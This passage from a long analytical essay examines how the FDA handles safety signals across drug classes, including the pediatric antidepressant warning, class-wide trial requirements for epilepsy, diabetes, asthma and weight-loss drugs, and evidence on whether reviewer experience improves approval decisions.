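The agency later told Congress that Mosholder's presentation might have looked like an official conclusion and led patients who were benefiting from the drugs to stop taking them. The worry was reasonable, because untreated depression is dangerous and Mosholder himself warned against stopping treatment suddenly. But it was a weaker reason to withhold the analysis from an expert committee, whose members could have heard its limitations at the same time. The FDA had also already issued a public advisory to doctors before the meeting, which said that no patient had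 died by suicide in the 20 trials then under review, but that the agency could not rule out a higher risk of suicidality with any of the eight drugs tested.

The two sides also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Mosholder finished his memo on 18 February and recommended discouraging the use of unapproved antidepressants in children, especially the use of drugs other than fluoxetine to treat depression. Fluoxetine had the best evidence of benefit and appeared to carry the least risk. Two of his superiors, Anne Trontell and Mark Avigan, attached notes of disagreement. Mosholder recalled that Trontell wanted to advise caution with all the drugs without steering patients towards one of them.

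The committee had asked for stronger labels even without his analysis. In March, the FDA asked companies to add a warning telling doctors to watch patients closely for suicidality, with a note that nobody had established that the drugs caused it.

Columbia's results were ready by July. With the reclassified events, suicidal thoughts and behavior were 1.8 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo. This was close to Mosholder's earlier figure of 1.86, though the two analyses counted somewhat different events. In August, *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum* (Seligman and Trontell, 2004) described the two sets of results as very similar. Trontell had disagreed with Mosholder's memo in March.

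The reclassification took most of a year and hardly changed the estimate. The FDA could not have known this beforehand, and some of the companies' classifications were bad enough to justify the work. But the FDA could have acted provisionally on the data, as Mosholder had proposed, while it checked them.

Britain's regulator acted sooner than the FDA, and by 10 December 2003 had advised against five antidepressants for depressed children, including paroxetine, venlafaxine, sertraline and citalopram. It considered the drugs one by one, gave weight to the poor evidence that most of them worked, and judged that only fluoxetine's benefits outweighed its risks. Even an uncertain risk may be reason enough to advise against a drug with no proven benefit. The FDA did not regard the failed trials as proof that the drugs were ineffective. Laughren thought that about half of all apparently adequate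 trials fail even for antidepressants that work in adults, so two failures in children were weak evidence that a drug did not work.

### From a pooled result to a boxed warning

Shortly before its next advisory meeting, the FDA obtained results from the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, which the National Institute of Mental Health had sponsored. Fluoxetine again helped depressed teenagers, but more patients had suicidal events on the drug than on placebo. In earlier trials, fluoxetine had seemed to be an exception to the suicide risk, and a warning that exempted it would soon have needed correcting.

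The committee met on 13 and 14 September 2004. Its briefing papers included Mosholder's analysis and a new one by Tarek Hammad, an FDA safety reviewer who had used Columbia's classifications. Laughren (2004), in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting*, told the members that the data were still not "black and white". Results differed between drugs, and even between trials of the same drug. The FDA had requested patient-level data to help explain such differences, but it had tested several explanations and found none satisfactory.

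Laughren asked the committee whether the risk applied to all nine drugs, to some types of antidepressant or only to particular products. This could not be determined from the trials, because the intervals for individual drugs overlapped widely and the companies had tested their products in different patients and for different conditions. Mosholder's statistical test found no sign that the ratios differed between trials, but with so few events such a test can easily miss real differences.

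The members voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. The Associated Press (2004) reported that they also wanted patients to receive a leaflet and recommended that the FDA consider making parents sign a form. Thomas Newman, a member of the pediatric committee, told the Los Angeles Times in *FDA Panels Urge Strong Warnings on Antidepressants* that there was very strong evidence of harm and not very good evidence that the drugs worked. The chairman, Wayne Goodman, cautioned that strong warnings might cause a backlash.

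On 15 October the FDA ordered manufacturers to put the warning on all antidepressants, according to *Suicide in pediatrics*. The FDA also advised doctors to monitor young patients closely, ideally seeing them weekly for the first four weeks. Its final analysis covered 24 trials and about 4,400 patients. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that another analysis, with different statistical methods, found 3% on a drug and 2% on placebo.

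Later analyses found similar increases. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* describes an analysis of 22 short trials submitted to European regulators. Among young people treated for depression, the odds of suicidality were 1.67 times as high on antidepressants (interval 1.05 to 2.65). For anxiety the figure was 1.33, but the interval was so wide (0.33 to 5.35) that the trials could not show whether the drugs raised the risk. A broader analysis by Bridge and colleagues found an increase of 0.7 percentage points (0.1 to 1.3), or one extra case for every 143 patients. It also estimated that one patient benefited for every eight treated. These analyses use many of the same trials, so they are better evidence that the result holds under different methods than that it holds in new patients.

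### What each company was missing

A company that relied on published trials would have encountered the bias that Turner and colleagues described. In 2003, British researchers looked for published trials of the newer antidepressants in depressed children. They found two of fluoxetine, one of paroxetine, two of sertraline and none of citalopram that met their criteria. In the published trials, paroxetine and sertraline looked about neutral or slightly beneficial on balance. When the researchers added unpublished results from a review by Britain's drug safety committee, the risks of both drugs outweighed the benefits. The results for citalopram and venlafaxine were also unfavorable, and only fluoxetine still looked favorable.

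Laughren notes that one journal article presented the sertraline program as a success by pooling two similar trials that had each failed separately. This suggests that a company may pool trials when it is looking for a benefit.

The British comparison also shows that outsiders could learn a lot from summaries once a regulator had released them, but they could not re-examine individual cases. Finding out whether a pencil injury was an accident required getting the child's record from the company, along with the records of similar patients in competitors' trials, and having the same experts judge them all. The FDA could get these records from every company, but no company could demand them from its rivals.

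### Adults, and whether the warning did harm

Adult trials had generally looked reassuring. An early FDA analysis of 234 trials in adults with depression found no difference in completed suicides between drug and placebo. GSK's adult trials of paroxetine also showed essentially no difference in suicidal events, although its pediatric trials did show one. When the FDA later broke down its adult data by age, it found a pattern that the overall average had hidden, with signs of increased suicidality in young adults, no increase in middle age and a lower risk among the elderly. *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts* records that an advisory committee recommended extending the warning to young adults in late 2006.

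Critics argue that the warning frightened doctors and parents away from antidepressants, and that some young people attempted suicide because their depression went untreated. *Duty to Warn*, published in 2020, defends the warning as justified by the evidence. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The trials measured what happened to patients in the weeks after they started a drug or a placebo, under regular observation, and they typically excluded patients who were already suicidal. They could not measure what happens when a teenager gets no treatment. Laughren raised the possibility in January 2004 that an antidepressant could increase suicidal behavior in the first few weeks but reduce it over a longer period. If so, the FDA could have been right about the drugs and its warning could still have done harm.

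Comparing suicide attempts before and after the boxed warning is difficult because news of the risk came out gradually. The FDA issued public advisories in June 2003, October 2003 and March 2004, before the boxed warning, and newspapers covered the dispute throughout. Any fall in prescribing might have begun at any of these points, and other influences on teenagers' mental health were also changing. The warning also told doctors and families to watch for suicidal behavior, so they may have noticed and reported attempts they would previously have missed. A more convincing study would compare similar patients whose doctors responded differently to the warning, and follow them long enough to count both the early harm and any later benefit.

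## When does a signal in several firms' drugs lead to tests for all of them?

Companies had finished their antidepressant trials before the FDA asked about suicidality, and they had not designed them to measure it. When pooling old trials cannot settle a question, someone has to run new ones. The FDA can prompt new trials by telling every sponsor in a field what evidence it expects before approval, or by ordering a study after approval.

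### The power to order a study

Until 2007, the FDA could seldom order research on a drug already on the market and otherwise had to negotiate for it. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) lists the exceptions, such as studies of drugs that the agency had approved early, based on provisional evidence, and studies in children that it had let a company postpone. The FDA Amendments Act of September 2007 added section 505(o)(3) to the drug statute. Under that section, the agency may require research to assess a known serious risk, to follow up a signal of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk that existing data suggest is possible.

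The law also lets the FDA base an order on information about chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, so a company may have to run a study because of a rival's results even if its own trials show no problem. The law sets no numerical threshold, and the FDA decides which scientific data are good enough.

The FDA must consider cheaper methods first. Before ordering a study, such as an analysis of medical records or an animal experiment, it must find that side-effect reports and its surveillance system won't answer the question. Before ordering a clinical trial, in which researchers decide who gets the drug, it must find that a study won't be enough. The company can discuss the design with the FDA and appeal the order, but the FDA doesn't need its consent. A company that misses its deadlines without good cause may be fined up to $10 million in a single proceeding. It is also barred from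 shipping the drug across state lines, which is presumably the greater threat if the drug is successful.

These orders go to individual companies. To reach a whole class, the FDA typically starts with a pooled analysis and takes it to an advisory committee, whose votes do not bind the agency. The FDA can then order label changes or studies, or publish guidance for companies still developing similar drugs. Guidance is formally only a recommendation, but a sponsor that ignores it risks having the FDA reject its application.

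### A heart test for almost every new drug

The QT interval is the part of each heartbeat, usually around 400 milliseconds, in which the heart's lower chambers contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen it, mostly by blocking a potassium channel in heart cells, and in rare cases this leads to a fatal heart rhythm. Between 1998 and 2000, the allergy drug terfenadine, the antibiotic grepafloxacin and the heartburn drug cisapride all left the American market for this reason. They came from three companies and treated unrelated conditions, so no one would have grouped them by use.

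Deaths from this cause are too rare to show up in ordinary trials, but the lengthening is easy to measure. In 2005 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline called ICH E14, named after the body where they negotiate common testing rules. It asked sponsors of nearly all new drugs that circulate in the blood to run a "thorough QT study", even if no one suspected a problem.

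Healthy volunteers usually take the new drug, a placebo and an older drug that lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study fails to detect the older drug's effect, a finding that the new drug has no effect isn't reliable. The new drug passes if the upper confidence limit for its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. A drug that fails can still reach the market, but its sponsor has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

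Withdrawals for this reason have since become very rare. But the interval is an imperfect guide to the danger: the heart drug amiodarone lengthens it considerably and seldom causes the fatal rhythm. Some companies have probably abandoned harmless compounds after a bad result, but nobody knows how many because those compounds weren't tested further. Since 2015 regulators have also accepted careful measurements from early dosing trials, sometimes in place of the separate study.

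### One warning for eleven epilepsy drugs

After some trials of epilepsy drugs showed signs of suicidality, the FDA asked 14 manufacturers to search their data again, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Requests Suicidality Event Review For Epilepsy Drugs*. It based the request on its antidepressant analysis but gave more exact instructions than before. The companies classified the events themselves, using Columbia's method and case descriptions that concealed which treatment each patient had received. The FDA's *Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality* (2008) says that reviewers fixed their statistical plan before analysing the data. The agency sent its first letters in March 2005 and was still asking for missing information in January 2007.

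The analysis covered 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in 104 of 27,863 patients on a drug and 38 of 16,029 on placebo. When the FDA compared patients within each trial, the odds were 1.80 times as high on the drugs (interval 1.24 to 2.66). This meant roughly one extra case for every 530 patients. Two-thirds of the trials had no such event in either group, so sponsors could have learned nothing about the risk from most of the trials.

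It was less clear whether the result applied to all 11 drugs. Only topiramate (odds ratio 2.53) and lamotrigine (2.08) had statistically significant results individually. Carbamazepine (0.65) and divalproex (0.72) had odds ratios below 1, which would suggest a lower risk than placebo, and felbamate's small trials had no events. Topiramate and lamotrigine also accounted for 67 of the 104 cases among patients taking a drug. Without them, the crude rates are 0.21% on the other nine drugs and 0.19% on placebo. This calculation is biased against the FDA's case, because it removes the two clearest signals after the fact and mixes trials in different kinds of patients. But it shows how little evidence there was against some of the individual drugs.

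The drugs also work in different ways. The FDA compared several groups of drugs by mechanism and found no pattern. In *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs* (2008), it took this as a sign that the risk applied to every epilepsy drug. *The FDA alert on suicidality and antiepileptic drugs* (2009) treats the same variety as a reason not to group them. The trials could not settle this because the confidence intervals for individual drugs were so wide. *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* describes carbamazepine and valproic acid (closely related to divalproex) as protective, but the data don't establish this, since both intervals include a substantial increase in risk.

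In July 2008 the FDA's advisers opposed a boxed warning on antiepileptic drugs, Psychiatric News reported in *FDA Committees Advise Against Black-Box Warning on Antiepileptics*. Experts at the meeting feared that the warning would frighten patients into interrupting their treatment, which could be fatal, according to PsychiatryOnline. The FDA agreed, and that December it used its new powers to require an ordinary warning and a patient leaflet for the whole class.

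The FDA also wanted better data from future trials. Its *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), which revises a 2010 draft and is still a draft itself, advises sponsors to ask patients directly about suicidal thoughts at every planned visit. It covers all psychiatric and epilepsy drugs, other neurological drugs that act on the brain, and drugs similar to several others that had raised suspicion, including some acne and weight-loss drugs. Researchers sort the answers into 11 standard categories. The FDA will consider other questionnaires, but warns that using a mix would make signals harder to find when it pools different companies' trials. The first questions take a minute or two, and *Study site experiences and attitudes toward prospective assessments of suicidal ideation* found that trial staff generally viewed the assessments favorably.

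Afra points out that these assessments later supplied evidence against the class warning. *Suicidality Risk of Newer Antiseizure Medications* (Klein, Devinsky and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials of five newer epilepsy drugs. Suicidal thoughts occurred in 12 of 4,000 patients on a drug (0.30%) and 7 of 1,996 on placebo (0.35%), and the paper concluded that no current evidence justified a class warning for these five. With only 19 cases, however, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.34 to 2.2, which includes both no effect and the increase the FDA had found in the older drugs. Three patients on the newer drugs attempted suicide and none on placebo did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

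Studies of patients in ordinary care haven't resolved the matter either. *Non-psychotropic medication and risk of suicide or attempted suicide* describes one in which people with epilepsy who took these drugs had a lower risk than those who didn't (odds ratio 0.59), but in the FDA's trials the relative risk was highest among people with epilepsy. Another study found more suicidal acts with gabapentin than with topiramate, even though topiramate had one of the clearest signals in the trials. Doctors choose who gets which drug, so differences between the patients may explain some of these results.

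### The heart-safety rule for diabetes drugs

Companies test diabetes drugs mainly by measuring blood sugar. Before 2008 their trials were fairly short and enrolled few patients with serious heart disease, although cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes. One early warning came from a trial published in 1970, in which cardiovascular deaths were about two and a half times as frequent among patients who took the diabetes drug tolbutamide as among those who only followed a diet.

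In 2007 two outsiders, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic, found the signal that changed policy by pooling 42 trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia), a GSK drug. Patients on rosiglitazone had 43% more heart attacks than those on placebo or other diabetes treatments, and 64% more cardiovascular deaths, though the increase in deaths fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the trials came from a public register that GSK had set up after a lawsuit over its paroxetine trials in children. Nissen and Wolski didn't need confidential files or competitors' data, but only a regulator could make GSK's rivals respond to the findings.

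Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, call the experience with rosiglitazone the main reason for the rule that followed. Another reason was a 2008 trial in which 257 patients died under intensive blood-sugar treatment and 203 under standard treatment, which suggested that the danger might not be confined to one drug.

An advisory committee met in July 2008. That December, FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set out a rule for every new type 2 diabetes drug, even if its own trials showed no sign of harm. The sponsor had to divide the cardiovascular risk on its drug by the risk in the comparison group and calculate a 95% interval for this ratio. What happened next depended on the interval's upper end:

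- At 1.8 or above, the sponsor needed more data before applying for approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally order another trial under section 505(o)(3).
- Below 1.3, the sponsor generally needed no further heart trial.

The FDA also said that a ratio with a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end was below 1.8.

These limits determine how many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths a sponsor has to observe. If the two groups are equal in size and have D events between them, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 2/√D. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of staying under a limit L, ln L has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Therefore:

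D = (3.24 × 2 / ln L)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 610. Novo Nordisk's pre-approval trial of semaglutide, which had to meet the 1.8 limit, set a minimum of 122 events.

Applications that predated the rule had far fewer events. The table uses event counts from the FDA (2018) for three drugs with such applications. The upper limits are calculated with the formula's standard error, assuming that the drug has no effect and the groups are equal in size.

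| Drug | Events in original trials | Upper limit | Events in later heart trial | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

On the original evidence, even a perfectly safe drug would typically have missed the 1.8 limit.

By October 2018, sponsors had completed eight heart trials under the rule. None found an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and some found a reduction. These results led the FDA to approve Jardiance (empagliflozin) and Victoza (liraglutide) for reducing cardiovascular deaths, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. Companies might never have discovered these benefits if the FDA had not required them to test for cardiovascular harm.

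The trials were less useful for comparing rival drugs. More patients were hospitalized for heart failure on saxagliptin than on placebo. The increase was about as large for alogliptin, a drug of the same type, but its trial was shorter and the result was not statistically significant. Canagliflozin's trials showed an increase in amputations, but the trial of empagliflozin, a similar drug, did not. The FDA had set a common limit but had not required a common trial design, so companies chose different patients and followed them for different lengths of time. As a result, the FDA could not tell whether the different results came from the drugs or from the way they were tested.

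In its draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), FDA withdrew the 2008 rule. Advisers had told the agency to require further trials only for drugs whose own development programs showed a signal. In place of the rule, FDA asks for broader evidence before approval, including 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late trials and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease.

The original rule may have been necessary despite the eight reassuring results. Nobody knew in 2008 how the trials would turn out, and a company with a worrying compound may have abandoned it early to avoid an expensive failure. After ten years, though, the case for testing every drug was weaker, because the FDA had acted on signals from older drugs and the newer types had not shown the same problem.

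### Rival companies run the same asthma trial

Long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) relax the muscles around the airways. In an early trial of one of them, salmeterol, 13 patients on the drug died of asthma, compared with three on placebo, so LABAs sold for asthma carried boxed warnings. But many patients took a LABA in the same inhaler as a steroid that treats the underlying inflammation, and it wasn't clear whether the danger remained for them.

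In 2011 the FDA ordered the companies selling LABAs to run safety trials. GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and AstraZeneca each ran a 26-week trial in adults and teenagers that compared their combination of a LABA and a steroid with the steroid alone. GlaxoSmithKline ran another in children. Novartis stopped a fifth trial when it took its drug off the American market. The adult trials all measured serious asthma-related events, and a single committee decided which events counted without knowing what the patients had taken. The FDA had lacked this consistency in 2003, when eight companies each reported suicidality differently.

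The companies designed each adult trial to rule out a doubling of the risk, and all three trials did. The FDA (2017) then combined the results for about 35,000 patients and reported 116 serious events with the combinations and 105 with the steroids alone, a ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.85 to 1.44). A single trial with a third of these events and the same ratio would have had an upper limit of about 1.7. Patients on the combinations also had fewer asthma attacks. In December 2017 the FDA announced that it had removed the boxed warning from the combinations but kept it on LABA-only inhalers.

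That warning had been about deaths, and the adult trials recorded only two, both in patients taking the combinations. Almost all the other events were hospital admissions. The decision therefore depended on the plausible assumption that a drug that makes asthma more deadly would also send more people to hospital. Measuring deaths directly would have required an enormous trial, but the result is still more reassuring about severe asthma in general than about deaths.

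### Clearing the weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The versions for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the day the FDA approved them, because of experience with older weight-loss medicines. The versions for diabetes had no such warning, even when they contained the same active ingredient.

The FDA began investigating GLP-1 drugs in July 2023 after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts in patients taking them. Its first review found no link, but individual trials had so few cases that the agency could not rule out a small risk. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and reported no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, depression, anxiety or psychosis (FDA, 2026). Insurance records from its Sentinel network were consistent with this result. In January 2026, the agency asked the makers of Saxenda,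 Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior.

A regulator needs more data to clear a class of drugs than to raise an alarm about it. The epilepsy analysis found a significant increase in risk with 142 cases, but ruling out even a 30% increase takes about 610 cases by the diabetes formula. The FDA's announcement on GLP-1 drugs gives no risk ratio or confidence interval, so doctors cannot tell from it how small an increase the analysis could rule out.

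### The price of treating drugs as a class

The trials are the largest expense. Saxagliptin's original trials had shown no clear sign of cardiovascular harm, yet its later heart trial enrolled 16,492 patients and followed them for a median of 2.1 years, or roughly 35,000 patient-years. Patients on saxagliptin made up about half of that total, still more than four times the minimum in the 2020 draft. Large companies can afford such trials more easily than small ones, so a uniform rule may also reduce competition.

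The FDA limited the delay to new drugs by letting sponsors meet the stricter 1.3 limit after approval. It said in 2008 that a robust plan need not lengthen development, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients*. But the FDA took more than six years after ordering the asthma trials to remove the boxed warning on the combinations. Eric Gartman, a physician quoted by MDedge, noted that the data had been available for some time before the FDA acted, and that the warning had deterred the occasional patient.

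A class warning may also attribute a risk to a drug that doesn't carry it. Michael Sperling, one of Klein's co-authors, argues in Thomas Jefferson University's *Suicide-Risk Warning on Anti-Seizure Medications Lacks Evidence* that uncontrolled seizures are more dangerous than the suicide risk the FDA described, so a warning that scares patients off their medicine could do more harm than good. But if the FDA had warned only about topiramate and lamotrigine, doctors might have switched patients to drugs that had the same risk but too few trials to show it. Regulators can at least state in a warning how strong the evidence is for each drug, which would help doctors more than a single figure for all of them.

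Testing requirements seldom cover every drug of the same kind. The 2008 diabetes rule covered only new drugs and left those already on sale, such as tolbutamide, for a separate guidance. Section 505(o)(3), which lets the FDA order a drug's maker to run a safety trial, does not apply to generic drugs approved as copies of an original. Once a patent expires, most patients may be taking a version that the section does not cover.

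## Do FDA reviewers decide better because they have seen many applications?

The FDA learned about the risks of antidepressants and epilepsy drugs by combining data from many trials. Its reviewers may also learn less formally, by reading applications from many companies. If so, an agency that sees every company's drugs would make better decisions even without pooling the data.

Seeing many applications plausibly helps FDA reviewers decide better, but the antidepressant case gives some reason to doubt this. Reviewers mostly saw no danger in the companies' pediatric submissions until GSK's results made them look again. Experience can also mislead a reviewer, who may dismiss a serious irregularity after seeing a hundred harmless ones.

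Few studies test this directly. At least three relate FDA employees' experience to the results of their work, but only one concerns drug reviewers, and that relationship was not its main subject.

### Years at the agency and later harm

In *The FDA Revolving Door*, Yang (2023) asked whether reviewers go easy on companies that might later hire them. Yang took reviewers' names from the FDA's documents on drugs it had approved and looked up their careers on LinkedIn. The sample covered 724 reviewers and 1,121 applications from 2009 to 2019. Yang measured safety by the number of adverse event reports (reports of suspected side effects) each drug received after approval. Yang included reviewers' years at the agency only as a control variable, so that differences in length of service would not distort the main comparison. Yang also controlled for job titles and used them to compare senior and junior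 reviewers who later joined drug companies.

Each extra year a reviewer had spent at the FDA was associated with about 0.4% more reports, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so there may be no relationship. Drugs whose reviewers had a senior title, such as team leader or director, had about 9% fewer reports. But a title reflects authority and promotion as well as experience, and senior staff may handle different applications.

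The result for years of service is also less informative than its small standard error suggests, because the reports concern a drug reviewed by a whole team, typically about six people. If the effect depends on the team's average experience, and members' years of service are unrelated to one another, Yang's method would show only about a sixth of the true effect, since ten extra years for one member raise the average by less than two years. Multiplying the estimate and its error by six gives a rough 95% interval for a team whose members all have ten more years of experience, from 11% fewer reports to 81% more. This is consistent with either a modest benefit or a considerable harm.

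The FDA does not disclose applications it has never approved, so a reviewer who stopped a dangerous drug gets no credit in Yang's data. Managers may give the hardest applications to their most experienced reviewers, which would make experience look harmful. Yang also measured experience in years at the agency, but the argument for cross-firm learning depends on how many similar drugs a reviewer has seen.

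Another of Yang's findings is better evidence that reviewers learn something. When a company employed former FDA reviewers with more review experience, its later drugs attracted fewer adverse event reports and were more likely to win approval without an initial rejection. The comparison is between drugs from the same company, so it doesn't merely reflect better companies hiring more reviewers. But a company might hire them while also improving its research in other ways. Fewer adverse event reports were associated with the experience of junior reviewers, and easier approval with the experience of senior reviewers, who may have learned more about getting through the process than about making a safe drug.

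### Inspectors who return to the same factory

The FDA also sends investigators to factories, and researchers have studied their experience more closely. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). An investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted future recalls well, but the results became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

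Siemsen suggested that managers and investigators may become familiar with each other, which lets the plant relax its standards. The team estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year and add $800,000 to the FDA's travel costs. If the FDA tends to send the same investigator back to plants it already worries about, that could explain part of the pattern.

These investigators were gaining experience of one firm, but the case for pooling depends on experience of many firms. The finding is therefore mildly encouraging for pooling, because rotation would also let each investigator compare more plants. It is also a warning for regulators whose staff work with the same few companies year after year.

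Investigators also differ widely in how likely they are to impose sanctions. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 drug factories. Other things being equal, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Training and inspection experience explained part of the variation. Decisions therefore depend on who makes them, but a stricter investigator isn't necessarily a better one, and the study examined inspection outcomes, not later harm to patients.

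### Does the second product get through faster?

If reviewers learn from the first product of a new type, they should need less time for the next one. Ariel Stern, a Harvard professor of business administration, found this pattern in medical devices in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first device of its kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than later ones.

Longer approval times for novel devices look like the result of a learning curve, but they seem to come mostly from uncertainty about procedure, such as which tests the FDA will want. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern did not blame a lack of scientific knowledge among reviewers either. Defibrillators under a new product code took longer even though the FDA had known the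 technology for years. A clear written guideline might remove much of the delay without making any reviewer more experienced.

Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for the company that arrives first, perhaps because patients with no treatment press harder for the first drug than for the fifth. In either case, the length of a review is weak evidence of whether the decision was right.

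The FDA's breakthrough therapy program, which gives companies extra guidance on promising drugs for serious illnesses, may be a better place to look for learning. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that it shortened clinical development by 23% without affecting the drugs' later safety. The effect was greatest for less experienced firms. FDA staff may have passed on general lessons from other companies' trials, which a newcomer would need more than a large company. But the result could also be explained by newcomers finding out what the agency expects.

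### Approvals before a deadline

A 1992 law introduced targets for FDA review times, generally six months for priority drugs and ten for the rest. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14% of 97 such drugs had these problems, against 3% of 216 others. That is about 14 drugs against six or seven, so reclassifying a handful could change the comparison considerably. Later papers challenged the result, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that these drugs have higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

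Regulators also seem to hurry when no deadline requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe and East Asia since 1980. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, about twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and in the week before major holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. The paper attributes this to officials wanting to finish pending work before a break.

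Drugs approved in these busy periods had more adverse event reports, about 20% more for December approvals. Taken alone, the American estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 50%. The European interval is about 6% to 32%. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the analysis counts a drug once for each disease it treats, so the same drug's reports can appear several times.

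Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Officials might leave difficult drugs until the end of the year, but December's drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target than other drugs.
- More patients might take the December drugs and so report more side effects. Adjusting for the size of the market in the United States did not remove the difference.
- Companies might time weak applications so that they come due in December. Drugs with a deadline in December had no more reports than others, whereas drugs that the FDA actually approved in December did.

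They also found the problem was worse in years when regulators had more to clear. When December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, each drug approved in the United States that December had about 10% more reports.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The low figure comes from multiplying 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports each, taking 20% of the total as excess, and assuming that 7.6% of those reports involve a death. Even this figure is shaky because it assumes that the drug caused every death in an excess report, when someone may report a death simply because the patient was taking the drug. Cohen and colleagues also say that faster approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, though it would be odd for regulators to be less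 cautious only in December.

This evidence is about workload, since generally the same people review drugs in November and December, and they don't lose experience in a month. It still matters for learning. If a hurried review makes a drug less safe, perhaps because reviewers miss an unsafe dose or a dangerous interaction, then the quality of the review affects patients and a more skilled reviewer could make a difference. But the surges also suggest that a very experienced agency can waste some of its experience by giving staff too little time.

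### Later warnings are a poor measure of mistakes

One way to judge reviewers might be by how often the drugs they approve later have safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% had a significant safety event. There were 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. Events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biologics (such as medicines made from living cells), drugs with accelerated approval and drugs approved near a deadline.

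Many of these events were not mistakes by reviewers, so the one-third figure overstates how often reviewers failed. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*, the events came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and earlier research by the same group had found that most of the main trials behind approvals involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of including no such case. Even an experienced reviewer could not then find the harm in the trial's data.

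Some safety events result from the FDA doing its job well. When it adds a warning to a whole class of drugs after a pooled analysis, as it did with antidepressants, the warning may count as a safety event for every drug in the class. This might be one reason for the high rate among psychiatric drugs.

Selection also affects the link between speed and safety. Scientific American reported that drugs the FDA approved in under 200 days had fewer problems, and the researchers suggested that some applications can be decided faster because their evidence is clearer. A drug with clear evidence can be approved quickly and prove safe whoever reviews it. Researchers who compare experienced reviewers with new ones therefore have to make sure that both groups received equally difficult applications.

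### How experience survives, and how it leaves

The FDA preserves experience mainly by grouping its reviewers by illness. If one division receives most applications for psychiatric drugs, its staff can remember an earlier one even after the person who handled it has left, provided that someone else worked on it too. But boundaries between groups can also separate people who should be talking. Khair ElZarrad, a former head of medical policy at the FDA's drug center, criticises the "artificial divide" between the staff who handle drugs, biologics and devices. In *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026), he recalls that some of his best experiences at the agency came when people held positions in two centers at once.

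Reviewers also leave a written record. Each specialist on a team writes an evaluation with a recommendation, which supervisors consider before the agency decides. These documents record the reasons for a decision much better than they record reviewers' doubts, and a later reviewer has to know that a document is worth looking for. In 1996, for example, an FDA reviewer raised a question about Zoloft's pediatric trials, but it apparently influenced nobody.

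The FDA loses much of the remaining experience when reviewers leave. Of the reviewers in Yang's sample, 52.5% were still at the agency in May 2021. Another 19.6% had joined drug companies that submitted applications during the period, and the rest had gone elsewhere. Janet Woodcock, who formerly ran the FDA's drug center, said that companies could pay twice as much as the agency. When a reviewer moves to a drug company, that company benefits from some of what the reviewer learned from many companies at public expense.

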